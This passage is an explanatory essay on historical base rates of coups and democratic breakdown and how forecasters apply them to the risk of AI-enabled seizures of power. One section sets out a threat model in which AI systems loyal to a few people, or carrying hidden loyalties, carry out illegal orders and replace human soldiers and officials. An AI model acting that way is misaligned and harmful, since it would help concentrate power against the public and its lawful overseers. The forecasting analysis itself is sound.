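# How often power is seized and held: historical base rates and forecasts about AI

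## What base rates are and why AI forecasters turn to political history

No one has yet used artificial intelligence to seize control of a state, so forecasters have no past cases to count when they estimate how likely this is in the coming decades. Researchers on AI often start instead with the many cases in political history of people seizing states by other means. Tom Davidson, who studies AI and seizures of power at the research organisation Forethought, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that there were more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, most of them outside mature democracies. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* starts from a similar observation, that democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship and mature democracies almost never have coups.

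Based on these figures, seizures of state power seem fairly common worldwide but very unusual in a country like the United States. Using the figures to make a forecast about AI requires some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

### Counting past cases

A base rate is how often an event has happened among comparable past cases. The cases that a forecaster accepts as comparable are called the reference class. Political scientists usually count in country-years (one country over one year). *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026), a statistical study of coups, covers 10,764 country-years. A coup succeeded in 376 of them and failed in 463, and the other 9,925 had no coup. The base rate is therefore 7.8 percent a year for all coups, failed or successful (839 country-years), and 3.5 percent a year for successful coups alone.

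The 7.8 percent base rate is not a believable forecast for Denmark. A forecaster can narrow the reference class to rich countries or old democracies, which resemble Denmark more closely, but the estimate becomes less reliable because there are fewer cases. If the class is a single country that has never had a coup, the base rate is zero, which is not believable as a forecast either. Choosing among classes that give different answers is called the reference class problem, and it is unusually hard in forecasts about AI.

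A base rate can serve as a forecaster's prior, the probability assigned before considering the details of the case. The forecaster efosong used one this way on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting site, for a coup question covering the six months from late September 2024. Other participants had arrived at a base rate of 40 to 50 percent; efosong independently reached the same range and entered 48 percent. But efosong also noticed that the others relied on counts from the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who call a coup successful only if it survives for seven days, while the question had no seven-day rule. A base rate calculated under one definition of an event can be wrong for a question that defines the event differently.

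A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given period, provided it has not happened before. Suppose that out of 100 democracies, two collapse in the first year and two more in the second. The hazard rate is 2 percent in the first year and slightly higher in the second, 2 out of 98, because the two that have already collapsed are no longer at risk. Hazard rates suit questions about survival, such as how long a democracy lasts or how long a dictator stays in power.

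### Risk over many years

Most figures in this field are yearly, while most questions about AI concern decades. If the hazard is h in every year, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times. The cumulative risk is whatever is left:

cumulative risk over T years = 1 − (1 − h)^T

With a hazard of 1 percent a year, the risk over 30 years is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 percent. (Simply adding up the years would give 30 percent, which is too high, and after a century it would give an absurd 100.)

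The same formula run backwards turns a long-range forecast into a yearly one. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), Davidson discussed the risk of an AI-enabled coup, a seizure of state power in which AI systems do essential work that once required human supporters. The notes to a rebroadcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, give the estimate as 10 percent over the next 30 years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.35 percent a year. The risk is probably uneven, though, because it depends on systems more capable than today's. If the first ten years carried no risk, each of the remaining twenty would need a hazard of about 0.53 percent to reach the same total.

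The formula also works across countries. Political scientists writing for Good Authority about coup risk in 2017 pointed out that ten countries with a 10 percent risk each should produce one attempt on average. The chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent, if the risks are independent. So a forecaster can be fairly confident that one of the ten countries will have a coup attempt and still think an attempt is unlikely in any given country.

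Compounding a worldwide yearly rate over decades gives a poor estimate of any one country's risk, because coups tend to cluster in certain countries. If every country has a hazard of 8 percent a year, the formula gives a ten-year risk of 57 percent. If half the countries have a hazard of 16 percent and the other half have none, the yearly average is still 8 percent, but the ten-year risk for a country picked at random falls to 41 percent, because the coups recur in the same half.

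### Revising the prior

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a prior in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the evidence appears when the event happens than when it does not. Suppose the prior for a coup in some country this year is 8 percent, so the odds are 8 to 92. The forecaster then learns that the army has gone unpaid for months. If unpaid armies are three times as common in coup years as in other years (an invented figure), the new odds are 24 to 92, or a probability of about 21 percent. The odds triple, while the probability rises by a factor of about 2.6. When the prior is very small, the probability nearly triples too, so the same evidence would raise a prior of 0.35 percent to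 a little over 1 percent.

A researcher with good enough records could count how often armies went unpaid in years with coups and in years without them, and calculate the likelihood ratio. No such count exists for advanced AI, because it was absent from every past case. When a forecaster multiplies historical odds by some factor to allow for AI, that factor is a judgment about how much AI would change the risk.

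Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and experienced forecasters from May and June 2026. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, now count as authoritarian on the index the survey used. With no assumption about AI, the median expert expected that number to stay about the same through 2040. Assuming that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the other eight would also turn authoritarian.

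### Four events that are easy to confuse

"Seizing power" covers several things that researchers count separately, and their rates differ a good deal.

A coup attempt is an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. In Myanmar in February 2021, for example, the army detained the country's civilian leaders on the morning that a new parliament was due to sit. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting fall in democracy among the steepest in a single year since 2000. The report uses data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project for which more than 4,200 scholars and other experts have rated countries on hundreds of attributes.

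In a self-coup, the sitting leader breaks the law in a sudden move to stay in power or to remove the checks that other branches provide. The example in the same list is Tunisia, where President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021 and dissolved it in 2022, the year V-Dem's score for the country dropped.

Executive aggrandizement is slower, and much of it may be legal. An elected leader weakens the checks on the executive one at a time. Davidson's example in the 80,000 Hours interview is Hungary in the 2010s, where Viktor Orbán's government pressured the media and altered the electoral system. No one could point to a single day on which power was seized.

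Democratic breakdown means that a decline has turned a democracy into an autocracy, and any of these routes can lead to it. V-Dem once classed India as a democracy and now classes it as an autocracy, although nobody overthrew its government. A coup need not involve a breakdown, because the government it removes may not be democratic. In September 2022, officers in Burkina Faso overthrew a junta that had seized power that January.

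AI researchers do not always distinguish self-coups from slower takeovers by a head of state. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* on AXRP, Davidson divides coups into military coups and "executive coups", in which a head of state gradually fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists. He offers Venezuela as the clearest case of an executive coup and, when asked, agrees that this is the same thing as a self-coup. Treating the two as the same does little harm in conversation, but it causes problems when counting cases. A self-coup has a date and can visibly fail, so a researcher can list attempts and calculate the share that succeeded. Venezuela's decline went on for well over a decade, and most of it would not appear on such a list. Using the frequency of self-coups as the base rate for executive coups in Davidson's sense would therefore probably underestimate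 how often they happen.

Sources also use "autocratization" differently. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson uses it to mean that an elected leader removes checks on their power. V-Dem's researchers use it for any substantial decline in democracy, including when an already autocratic regime becomes more autocratic.

### Where the line for breakdown falls

Deciding whether a democracy has broken down requires a line between democracy and autocracy. V-Dem's researchers sort countries into four types of regime, two on each side of that line. The counts here are Nord and colleagues' figures for the end of 2025.

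| Regime type | What sets it apart | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | Denmark, Japan |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory voting rights and freedom of expression and association | 56 | Brazil, United States |
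| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom or fairness for them to be democratic | 57 | Hungary, India |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | China, Saudi Arabia |

Breakdown means a change from liberal or electoral democracy to electoral or closed autocracy. In 2025, the United States dropped from liberal to electoral democracy, losing its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years. In V-Dem's terms this is backsliding, a decline that begins in a democracy, but not breakdown, because the country remained a democracy. Bangladesh's move from electoral to closed autocracy in the same year was not breakdown either, because the country was already an autocracy.

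The line between democracy and autocracy is less sharp than it looks in the table. The ratings have margins of error, and 21 countries are close enough to the line that they could belong on either side. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies but accept that the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. This makes a base rate for breakdown uncertain too, because a small change in a borderline country's score can add a breakdown to the record or remove one.

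Indices also define democracy differently. The Forecasting Research Institute survey used the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, and its eight large democracies include India, but V-Dem no longer classifies India as a democracy. A forecaster who applied a breakdown rate from V-Dem to the survey's question would be mixing two definitions, as efosong's fellow forecasters risked doing with the seven-day rule.

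### Attempts, success and holding

A forecast about the seizure of a state is easier to handle in three parts: how often anyone attempts it, how often attempts succeed, and how long the winner holds power. In the data from *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, coup activity occurs in 7.8 percent of country-years and succeeds in about 45 percent of those. Multiplying the two gives the 3.5 percent rate for successful coups. Aggrandizement fits this division less well, because the closest equivalent to an attempt is the start of a decline and the closest equivalent to success is a breakdown.

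The rate of coup attempts and their success rate are not independent. Plotters mostly want to avoid dying in a failed coup, so they tend to act when they think they can win. The 45 percent success rate therefore covers only attempts that someone judged worth making, and it can't be used to predict how a coup would go in a country where no officer has thought one worth the risk. Anything that raised the odds of success would presumably also tempt more people to try, so both numbers would rise.

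Forecasts most easily leave out whether those who seize power can hold it. On AXRP, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because discontent had spread through so much of society. By the cumulative formula, a ruler with a 10 percent chance of losing power each year has a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 4 percent chance of lasting thirty. If the yearly risk falls to 1 percent, the chance of lasting thirty years rises to 74 percent. These yearly risks are invented, but with any similar numbers, a technology that made coups harder to reverse would leave many more people living under rulers who took power in coups, even if coups were no more frequent than before.

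AI might change all three quantities. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers what would happen if AI systems loyal to a very few people could do that work instead. Attempts might become more common, because plotters would need to recruit fewer people who could refuse or inform on them. More attempts might succeed, because machines built to obey would carry out illegal orders, and because a group with sole use of the best systems could plan better than its opponents. The winners might last longer, because strikes and mutinies would have little effect on a regime that didn't need workers or soldiers. These effects are not certain. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that competition among AI companies could give many groups comparable systems, which would help a government's defenders as well as its enemies, and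 Davidson thinks that armed forces may well search the systems they buy for hidden loyalties.

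## Counting coups since 1950

Estimates of how often people attempt coups and how often they succeed come from lists that political scientists compile from news archives and earlier lists. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne maintain one of the most widely used lists, which applies the seven-day rule. Their *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) reported 457 attempts over those 61 years, of which 227 (49.7 percent) succeeded.

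They began by pooling 14 older datasets. After they matched up duplicates, 1,259 alleged coups remained, and they rejected almost two-thirds of them. For 171 they could find no evidence that anything had happened. Another 167 were mostly plots or rumours in which nobody made an open move against the leader, 153 were rebel fighting, and 52 were self-coups. The other rejects included popular protests, assassination attempts by outsiders and foreign invasions. That left 450 events, and a search of news reports added seven.

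Many of these exclusions follow from the requirement that the perpetrators come from inside the state. The 1953 overthrow of Iran's prime minister counts, despite the CIA's backing, because Iranians carried it out. Idi Amin's fall in Uganda in 1979 is excluded because the Tanzanian army drove him out.

By October 2023 the list had grown to 492 attempts, 245 of them successful, according to VOA's *Coups in Africa*. It has probably reached about 500 since. VOA gave 220 attempts for Africa, while Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa* gives 226 up to 2025, including a successful coup in Madagascar that October. The total is provisional. Powell and Thyne tentatively added an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026, and announced that larger updates in the coming weeks would lead to "substantial revisions".

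### Other lists and other totals

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists more than twice as many events, with 1,161 between 1945 and early 2026. Of these, 472 were successful coups, 408 were failed attempts and 281 were conspiracies thwarted before the plotters acted.

The Cline Center also defines a coup more broadly. The target can be a legislature or a court, so self-coups qualify. The perpetrators can come from outside the state, and the "dissident coup" category covers small groups that may include former officials, religious leaders or business owners. If the head of an AI company used the company's systems to overthrow a government, the Cline Center could count it as a coup, while Powell and Thyne could do so only if the perpetrators included people inside the state.

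Marshall and Marshall (2019), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook*, use a stricter definition of success, which requires the new executive to exercise power for at least a month. They also leave out countries that have never had more than 500,000 people, such as Seychelles, where Powell and Thyne record a coup in 1977. Using the Marshalls' data, Pew Research Center (2017) counted 225 successful coups between the end of the Second World War and November 2017.

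*Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced the Colpus dataset because no global list recorded who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how they were related to the ruling regime. The same researchers' *Historical Dictionary of Modern Coups d'État* documents about 582 attempts in 108 countries over the 75 years from 1946.

The table below converts these totals into base rates, using roughly 12,000 country-years since 1950. The rates are approximate, but the differences between them are much too large to be due to errors in the number of countries.

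| What the forecaster counts | Period | Events | Events per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful coups, Powell and Thyne | 1950–2023 | 245 | 2 |
| Successful coups, Marshall and Marshall | 1946–2017 | 225 | 2 |
| Successful coups, Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 472 | 4 |
| All attempts, Powell and Thyne | 1950–2023 | 492 | 4 |
| All attempts, *Historical Dictionary of Modern Coups d'État* | 75 years from 1946 | 582 | 5 |
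| All attempts, Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 7 |
| Attempts and thwarted conspiracies, Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 9 |

The base rate for "a coup" can therefore be anywhere from 2 to 9 per 100 country-years. Counting failures as well as successes doubles Powell and Thyne's rate. Using the Cline Center's broader definition nearly doubles it again, and including conspiracies adds about another third. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* reports a rate of 7.8 percent, near the top of the range. It finds coup activity in far more country-years than there are coups on Powell and Thyne's whole list, so its definition must be broader than theirs.

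### Where and when coups happen

An average since 1950 is a poor guide to the present, because coups have become much rarer. Up to 2010, Powell and Thyne's list had about 5 attempts per 100 country-years. The 35 attempts they added between then and October 2023 work out to about 1.4 per 100 country-years.

Coup attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Twelve coups succeeded in 1963 and twelve in 1966. Africa's record shows why rates are more useful than counts here. The table below gives Powell and Thyne's counts of attempts and successes, as VOA reports them. The last column divides the attempts by the number of independent African states in each period.

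| Period | Attempts in Africa | Successful | Success rate | Attempts per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 6 | 3 | 50% | 9 |
| 1960s | 41 | 25 | 61% | 11 |
| 1970s | 42 | 18 | 43% | 9 |
| 1980s | 39 | 22 | 56% | 8 |
| 1990s | 39 | 16 | 41% | 7 |
| 2000s | 22 | 8 | 36% | 4 |
| 2010s | 17 | 8 | 47% | 3 |
| 2020 to October 2023 | 14 | 9 | 64% | 7 |

The number of attempts barely changed from the 1960s to the 1990s. But decolonization raised the number of states from 27 at the end of 1960 to 53 by the mid-1990s, so the average state's risk of an attempt fell by about a third. After 2000 the number of attempts fell too.

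The rise since 2020 took Africa's rate back to roughly its level in the 1990s. Soldiers took power in Mali, Chad, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, twice each in Mali and Burkina Faso. The news site Noon Post later counted at least ten successful coups and seven failed ones since 2020. More have followed, with the coup in Madagascar, another event that the Cline Center lists for Guinea-Bissau in November 2025, and the attempt in Niger in 2026. Powell told VOA that coups are increasingly confined to the world's poorest countries. One coup also tends to lead to others. Mali, for example, had no attempts for 20 years and then four in about a decade.

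In Latin America, by contrast, coup attempts have become rare. The region has the second-highest total in VOA's table, 146, but Powell and Thyne had already counted 145 in the Americas by 2010. A forecaster who used Latin America's average since 1950 as a prior for the 2020s would be relying almost entirely on attempts from the last century.

Comparisons between regions need care because their boundaries have changed. The 2011 paper lists 72 attempts in the Middle East and VOA's table lists only 44, while Africa's total is 51 higher in VOA's table. Some countries were probably moved from the Middle East to Africa.

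### Fewer attempts, but not fewer successes per attempt

In Africa, the success rate of coup attempts fell unevenly from 61 percent in the 1960s to 36 percent in the 2000s, then rose. In the 2010s it rose while attempts were still becoming rarer, which would not be expected if coups had simply become harder.

According to VOA, Powell attributes this to foreign governments, which during the Cold War generally recognized whoever controlled the capital but have since become much less tolerant of coups. Plotters are therefore more likely to wait until conditions at home are terrible or until they think they can survive sanctions. On this account, the weakest attempts no longer take place, so the remaining ones are more likely to succeed.

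The evidence that coups are becoming more successful is weak, however. Powell and Thyne noted in 2011 that 12 of the 18 attempts worldwide since 2003 had succeeded, and Quartz's *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful* made a similar point in 2016. But in Africa, where most recent coups have happened, only 8 of 22 attempts succeeded from 2000 to 2009, so the apparent trend may depend heavily on the starting year. The samples are also small. Nine successes in 14 attempts, for example, are compatible with an underlying success rate of about 39 to 84 percent. Worldwide, the success rate since 1950 is very close to one half. The evidence that attempts have become less common is much stronger.

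### Hard cases

Under the seven-day rule, Powell and Thyne count the August 1991 coup, in which Soviet hardliners removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, as a failure. They admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary, and they considered a rule based on whether the plotters installed a government of their choice. But that would require knowing what the plotters wanted. For example, the officers who seized power in Mauritania in 2005 held elections and barred soldiers from running, which may have been their aim from the start.

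Changing the threshold from a week to a month affects only coups reversed after more than a week but within a month. Powell told VOA that successful reversals usually come within a week or so, so some will fall close to the one-week threshold. Neither threshold is a good measure of lasting power. In Sierra Leone, soldiers overthrew the elected government in 1997, and West African troops restored it nine months later. Under either threshold, that coup counts as a success, as does Muammar Gaddafi's 1969 coup in Libya, after which he ruled for 42 years.

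Researchers sometimes agree on the facts but disagree about whether they amount to a coup. In October 2014, crowds in Burkina Faso stormed the National Assembly to stop President Blaise Compaoré from extending his 27-year rule. The head of the armed forces announced a transitional government, and Compaoré resigned. Powell and Thyne's data count this as a successful coup, while Marshall and Marshall list it as a resignation.

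Plots that the authorities stop early are even harder to count. In October 2000, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged coup plot. Powell and Thyne leave such cases out, partly because the press often misses them and partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. The Cline Center includes thwarted conspiracies, but an event's classification can change. It first recorded events in Brazil in December 2022 as an attempted coup and later reclassified them as a conspiracy. Leaving plots out makes the data more reliable, but the resulting base rate then excludes people who tried to organize a coup and were caught before they acted.

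### January 6, 2021

The attack on the US Capitol by supporters of President Donald Trump is the hard case that matters most for forecasts about the United States. The Cline Center explained its classification in a series of statements, the last of which was the Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022). Its definition has five criteria:

- someone must initiate the event;
- the target must have real control over national policy;
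- the threat to the target's power must be credible;
- the means must be illegal or irregular;
- the effort must be organized.

Two days after the attack, the center held off on classifying it because its researchers did not yet know whether anyone had organized the assault in advance, or whether the attackers meant to change who controlled the government or only to disrupt Congress. By late January 2021, they had concluded that at least one group had planned for violence and that one or more groups intended to take over Congress's authority to certify the election. They classified the event as an attempted dissident coup. In December 2022, after witnesses had testified to a House committee, they added a second label, attempted auto-coup (their term for a self-coup), citing credible evidence that Trump had been actively involved in trying to displace the authority of Congress.

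January 6 does not count as a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition, because Trump was the sitting executive and nobody was trying to unseat him. The U.S. base rate on their list is therefore zero. The Cline Center's list has one U.S. attempt in about 80 years, or 1.2 percent a year, which compounds to about 31 percent over 30 years. Neither rate deserves much trust. One event in 80 years is compatible with a yearly rate anywhere from 0.03 to 7 percent. The Cline rate also depends on what else the center includes. In 2021 its only other American entry was a 1948 conspiracy by members of the Communist Party, according to KTVZ, and its researchers were considering whether to add a 1996 murder by white supremacists.

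### Who leads coups

Civilians rarely lead coup attempts. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identifies the leaders of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020, most of whom were soldiers. Senior officers were the largest group, but middle-ranking and junior soldiers led a substantial share.

Senior and junior officers often have different aims and resources. *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises* (Eschenauer-Engler, 2023) compares two successful coups of 1969. In Libya, Gaddafi, a little-known captain, and other junior officers set out to abolish the monarchy. In Brazil, the three chiefs of staff replaced an ailing president and kept the military regime they already helped to run. Powell and Thyne count each as one success, but a forecaster who wants to know how often a small group overturns an entire political order would find a close match only in the Libyan coup.

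Civilians inside the government sometimes start coups, but they usually need soldiers to finish them. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried in 1962 and failed because too little of the military supported him. Powell and Thyne deliberately include such cases. A list of only the coups that soldiers started would probably omit many attempts that failed for lack of military support, making coups look more successful than they are.

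### The failures that nobody records

A similar bias affects every list. A successful coup is very hard to miss, because the country has a new leader and the world's press reports it. A failed attempt, however, may be over in an hour, in a country with few foreign correspondents and a government that does not want to discuss it. Marshall and Marshall are confident that their list of successful coups is complete, but describe their coverage of failed attempts as good and of plots as more questionable.

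Leaving out failed coups raises the measured success rate. If Powell and Thyne have found every success but only four-fifths of the failures, their 247 recorded failures imply about 309 real ones, and the true success rate would be 44 percent instead of 50. If they have found only half the failures, it would be 33 percent.

Nobody knows the true fraction of coup attempts that succeed, but additions to the lists suggest that the recorded fraction is too high because the lists miss more failures than successes. Between December 2022 and February 2026, the Cline Center's list grew from 975 events to 1,161. More than half of the new entries came from a search through Colpus and through events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. The net increase consisted of 31 successful coups, 62 failed attempts and 93 conspiracies. Excluding conspiracies, only a third of the additions were successes, compared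 with 56 percent of the attempts already on the list. Similarly, the data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) has a section for failed attempts missing from Powell and Thyne's data, but none for missing successes.

Powell and Thyne tested for reporting bias by checking whether the alleged coups for which they had found no evidence were concentrated in particular regions or years. The differences were not statistically significant. This is only mildly reassuring, since the test can use only events that some earlier researcher had heard of, and it does not compare failures with successes. Failed coups can also be overcounted, because a government that stages or exaggerates one adds a false failure to the record.

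If reporting has improved over the decades, the bias should be worst in the early years. Africa's 61 percent success rate in the 1960s may then be too high, because some failed attempts never reached a foreign newspaper. The rise since 2010 is harder to explain this way, because better reporting should have turned up more failures and lowered the rate.

A forecaster can calculate the rate of successful coups without knowing how many attempts failed, so failures missing from a list do not affect it. They do cause errors when a forecaster multiplies the attempt rate from one list by the success rate from another. For example, multiplying the Cline Center's 7 attempts per 100 country-years by Powell and Thyne's 50 percent success rate gives 3.5 successful coups per 100 country-years, but Powell and Thyne's own figure is 2.

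## How rarely rich, long-lived democracies break down

Coups are far more common in poor countries than in rich ones. Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, compared 121 countries between 1950 and 1982 and found that a government's risk of falling to a coup depended significantly on the country's economic level. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, cite Londregan and Poole's result that coups were 21 times more likely in the poorest countries than in the wealthiest. They report a similar pattern for democratic breakdown in general, whether soldiers or elected leaders cause it.

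### Income

Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi classed 135 countries as democracies or dictatorships in each year from about 1950 to 1990. They left out six countries that got at least half their income from oil. They compared breakdowns with income per person the year before, measured in 1985 US dollars and adjusted for price differences between countries.

| Income per person in the year before | Democratic country-years | Breakdowns | Breakdowns per 100 country-years |
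|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5 |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7 |
| $2,001–3,000 | 184 | 7 | 3.8 |
| $3,001–4,000 | 150 | 5 | 3.3 |
| $4,001–5,000 | 107 | 2 | 1.9 |
| $5,001–6,000 | 113 | 1 | 0.9 |
| $6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0 |

The richest democracy to break down was Argentina, where the army took over in 1976. Its income per person the year before was $6,055. Above that level, 32 democracies had no breakdowns in a combined 736 country-years. Recessions were dangerous in poorer democracies, but above $7,000 no democracy broke down, even in the 107 country-years that followed a year without growth.

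Przeworski and Limongi suggest that people in rich countries have less to gain from fighting over power. A group that wins a struggle for dictatorship takes all of the country's income instead of a share, but extra income matters less to people who already have plenty. A rich country also takes longer to recover from the destruction caused by the fighting. To check whether income merely reflects education, they accounted for years of schooling and found that income still predicted the survival of democracy.

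Przeworski and Limongi set the $6,055 threshold at the income of Argentina, the richest democracy that had fallen, so there could be no breakdowns above it in their data. Later years are a fairer test. *The US 2020 Election and Learning from History* (Przeworski 2021) counts about 1,300 further country-years in 40 democracies above Argentina's level, with one collapse, in Thailand in 2014, or about 0.08 percent a year.

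Hungary may be a second exception. *Democratic Resilience in the United States* (Kaufman 2025) describes it as the wealthiest backsliding country to succumb to authoritarianism, with an income of $25,703, but places it safely below the threshold, which the paper updates from $6,055 to $35,966. This update treats the $6,055 as 1975 dollars, but Przeworski and Limongi used 1985 dollars. US prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so the threshold should be nearer $18,000, well below Hungary's income.

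In a 2026 interview with Gultasli (*Professor Przeworski*), Przeworski still names Thailand as the only exception. He defines democracy as a system in which elections can remove governments, and Hungary's government recently lost an election. A forecaster who uses V-Dem's ratings, which class Hungary as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025, has to count two exceptions, which doubles the rate.

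### Age

Old democracies also break down less often than young ones. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 90 breakdowns between 1789 and 2008, of which 55 were military coups and 27 were executive takeovers, in which an elected leader undermines democracy from within. His article *Which Democracies Will Last* (2014) uses a statistical model to look for an age at which a democracy's risk of breakdown falls sharply and stays down, rather than choosing that age in advance.

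A democracy's risk of a coup falls sharply after about two decades. Svolik (2014), in *The hunt for stable democracy*, puts the yearly risk at 1 in 33 for a new democracy and 1 in 200 after that point. Over 30 years, the first rate would give a 60 percent chance of a breakdown and the second 14 percent.

Svolik found no such drop in the risk of executive takeovers as democracies age. His data included only 27 takeovers, so he could have missed a modest decline, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that two centuries of elections have reduced the risk of a presidential takeover in the United States as much as the risk of a military coup. Hungary, for example, had been a democracy for more than 25 years when V-Dem stopped classifying it as one.

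Age may also protect democracies less than the figures suggest. Fragile democracies tend to fail early, so the average risk among survivors would fall with age even if no individual democracy became safer.

### Treisman's estimates for the United States

Daniel Treisman estimated each country's risk of breakdown from its income, the age of its democracy and several other characteristics. *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy* (Treisman 2023) concludes that the probability of a breakdown in the United States is extremely low. An earlier draft, *Is democracy in danger* (Treisman 2021), gives detailed figures from survival models, which estimate how the hazard rate changes with a country's characteristics.

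One version counts countries as democracies if they score 6 or above on Polity, an index that runs from −10 to +10. In that version, a democracy about 2.7 times as rich as another had roughly half the hazard of breaking down. Each extra percentage point of economic growth cut the hazard by about 8 percent, while past breakdowns multiplied it by about four.

Treisman's estimate of the yearly risk of democratic breakdown in the United States varies by a factor of 30,000 depending on the index. It is 0.04 percent using Polity, 0.07 percent using V-Dem, and 0.00002 percent using the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, which records whether a country meets basic electoral conditions. The highest estimate, 0.6 percent, is for losing Freedom House's "free" rating, which is a milder event than becoming an autocracy.

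Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously and relies more on comparisons. Using Polity data, he estimates that Germany in 1932 was 115 times as likely to stop being a democracy as the United States was in 2018, and Chile in 1972 was 234 times as likely. The US economy would have to shrink by about 62 percent in a year to raise its risk to Chile's level. Among democracies that did fail, the lowest estimated hazard was 0.21 percent, for Greece in 1949, about five times the US figure.

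These models are more trustworthy if they can predict events they were not fitted to. Treisman fitted a simpler version, with only income and the state's administrative capacity, to data up to 1999 and used it to predict the number of breakdowns from 2000 to 2018. It predicted 22 on Polity's definition, and there were 22. It was nearly as accurate for Freedom House and the Lexical Index, but on V-Dem's definition it predicted 19 and there were 40. Even the accurate totals are weak evidence about the risk in the United States. Nearly all the predicted breakdowns would have been in poorer and younger democracies, so the model could get the world total right and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the safest countries.

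Polity scored the United States as no longer a democracy in 2020, an event that had a chance of about 1 in 2,500 under Treisman's model. Treisman excludes the score, arguing that it contradicts Polity's own coding rules. That may well be right, but the claim that no democracy as rich and old as the United States has failed then depends partly on a judgment about the United States itself. The estimates also predate the fall in US ratings in 2025.

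### "1 in 1.8 million"

Przeworski gave the most confident estimate for the United States. In 2020, after Donald Trump refused to commit to accepting the result of that year's election, Przeworski wrote that the chance of either side failing to respect the result was 1 in 1.8 million.

The estimate relies on alternations, elections after which one party hands power to another. Przeworski grouped elections from 1820 to 2008 into spells, unbroken runs of elections that followed the rules. Of 423 spells, 214 (51 percent) broke before the first alternation. Of those that reached one alternation, 17 percent broke before the next. That share fell to 7 percent after three alternations and 4 percent after six. Only 18 spells reached a seventh alternation, and none of them broke. By 2020, the United States had had 22 alternations.

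Przeworski could not get a chance of one in millions from 18 unbroken spells alone, so the 2021 article uses a probit regression. The regression gives each country a score based on its past alternations, income and electoral history, then uses the bell curve to convert that score into a probability of breakdown. A score of −1 means a 16 percent chance, and −2 means about 2 percent. At lower scores the probability shrinks much faster, to about 1 in 3.5 million at −5 and about 1 in a billion at −6.

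An invented example shows how much the result depends on the formula. Suppose a country with no alternations scores −1, and each alternation lowers the score by 0.175. The chance of breakdown is 6 percent after three alternations, 2 percent after six and 1 in 1.6 million after 22. If each alternation lowers the score by 0.15 instead, the chances after three and six are 7 and 3 percent. A sample of this size is too small to distinguish those figures from the first set. But after 22 alternations the chance is 1 in 117,000, about 14 times higher than before.

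Przeworski's figures vary in this way. *The American Exceptionalism* (Przeworski, 2020) gives 1 in 1.6 million elections, and the 2021 article gives roughly 1 in a billion. A diary from the spring of 2025 (Przeworski, 2025) gives 1 in 1.8 million, but per country-year. Since presidential elections are four years apart, that is about four times the risk per election.

*Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, an unsigned post on the blog Skeptonomics, re-estimated the risk from a public dataset of democracies and dictatorships. The dataset included 1,076 country-years of democracies more than 50 years old, and none of those democracies became a dictatorship. The post's 95 percent confidence interval for the annual risk, which assumes that every year is an independent trial with the same risk, runs from 0 to 0.34 percent. The top of that range is about 6,000 times Przeworski's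 estimate. Przeworski gave no margin of error, and because the estimate is practically zero, the true risk could be much higher but not much lower.

The two calculations cover slightly different events. A losing candidate could reject an election result without the country becoming a dictatorship, so Przeworski's event should be more likely. That makes a figure as low as 1 in 1.8 million even harder to defend.

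### What a record of zero can establish

The interval in the blog post follows from a short calculation that works for anything that has never happened. As in the formula for cumulative risk, a yearly hazard of h gives a (1 − h)^N chance of no breakdowns in N independent country-years. A high hazard would make a clean record very unlikely. The usual upper limit is the hazard at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5 percent:

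(1 − h)^N = 0.05, which gives h ≈ 3/N

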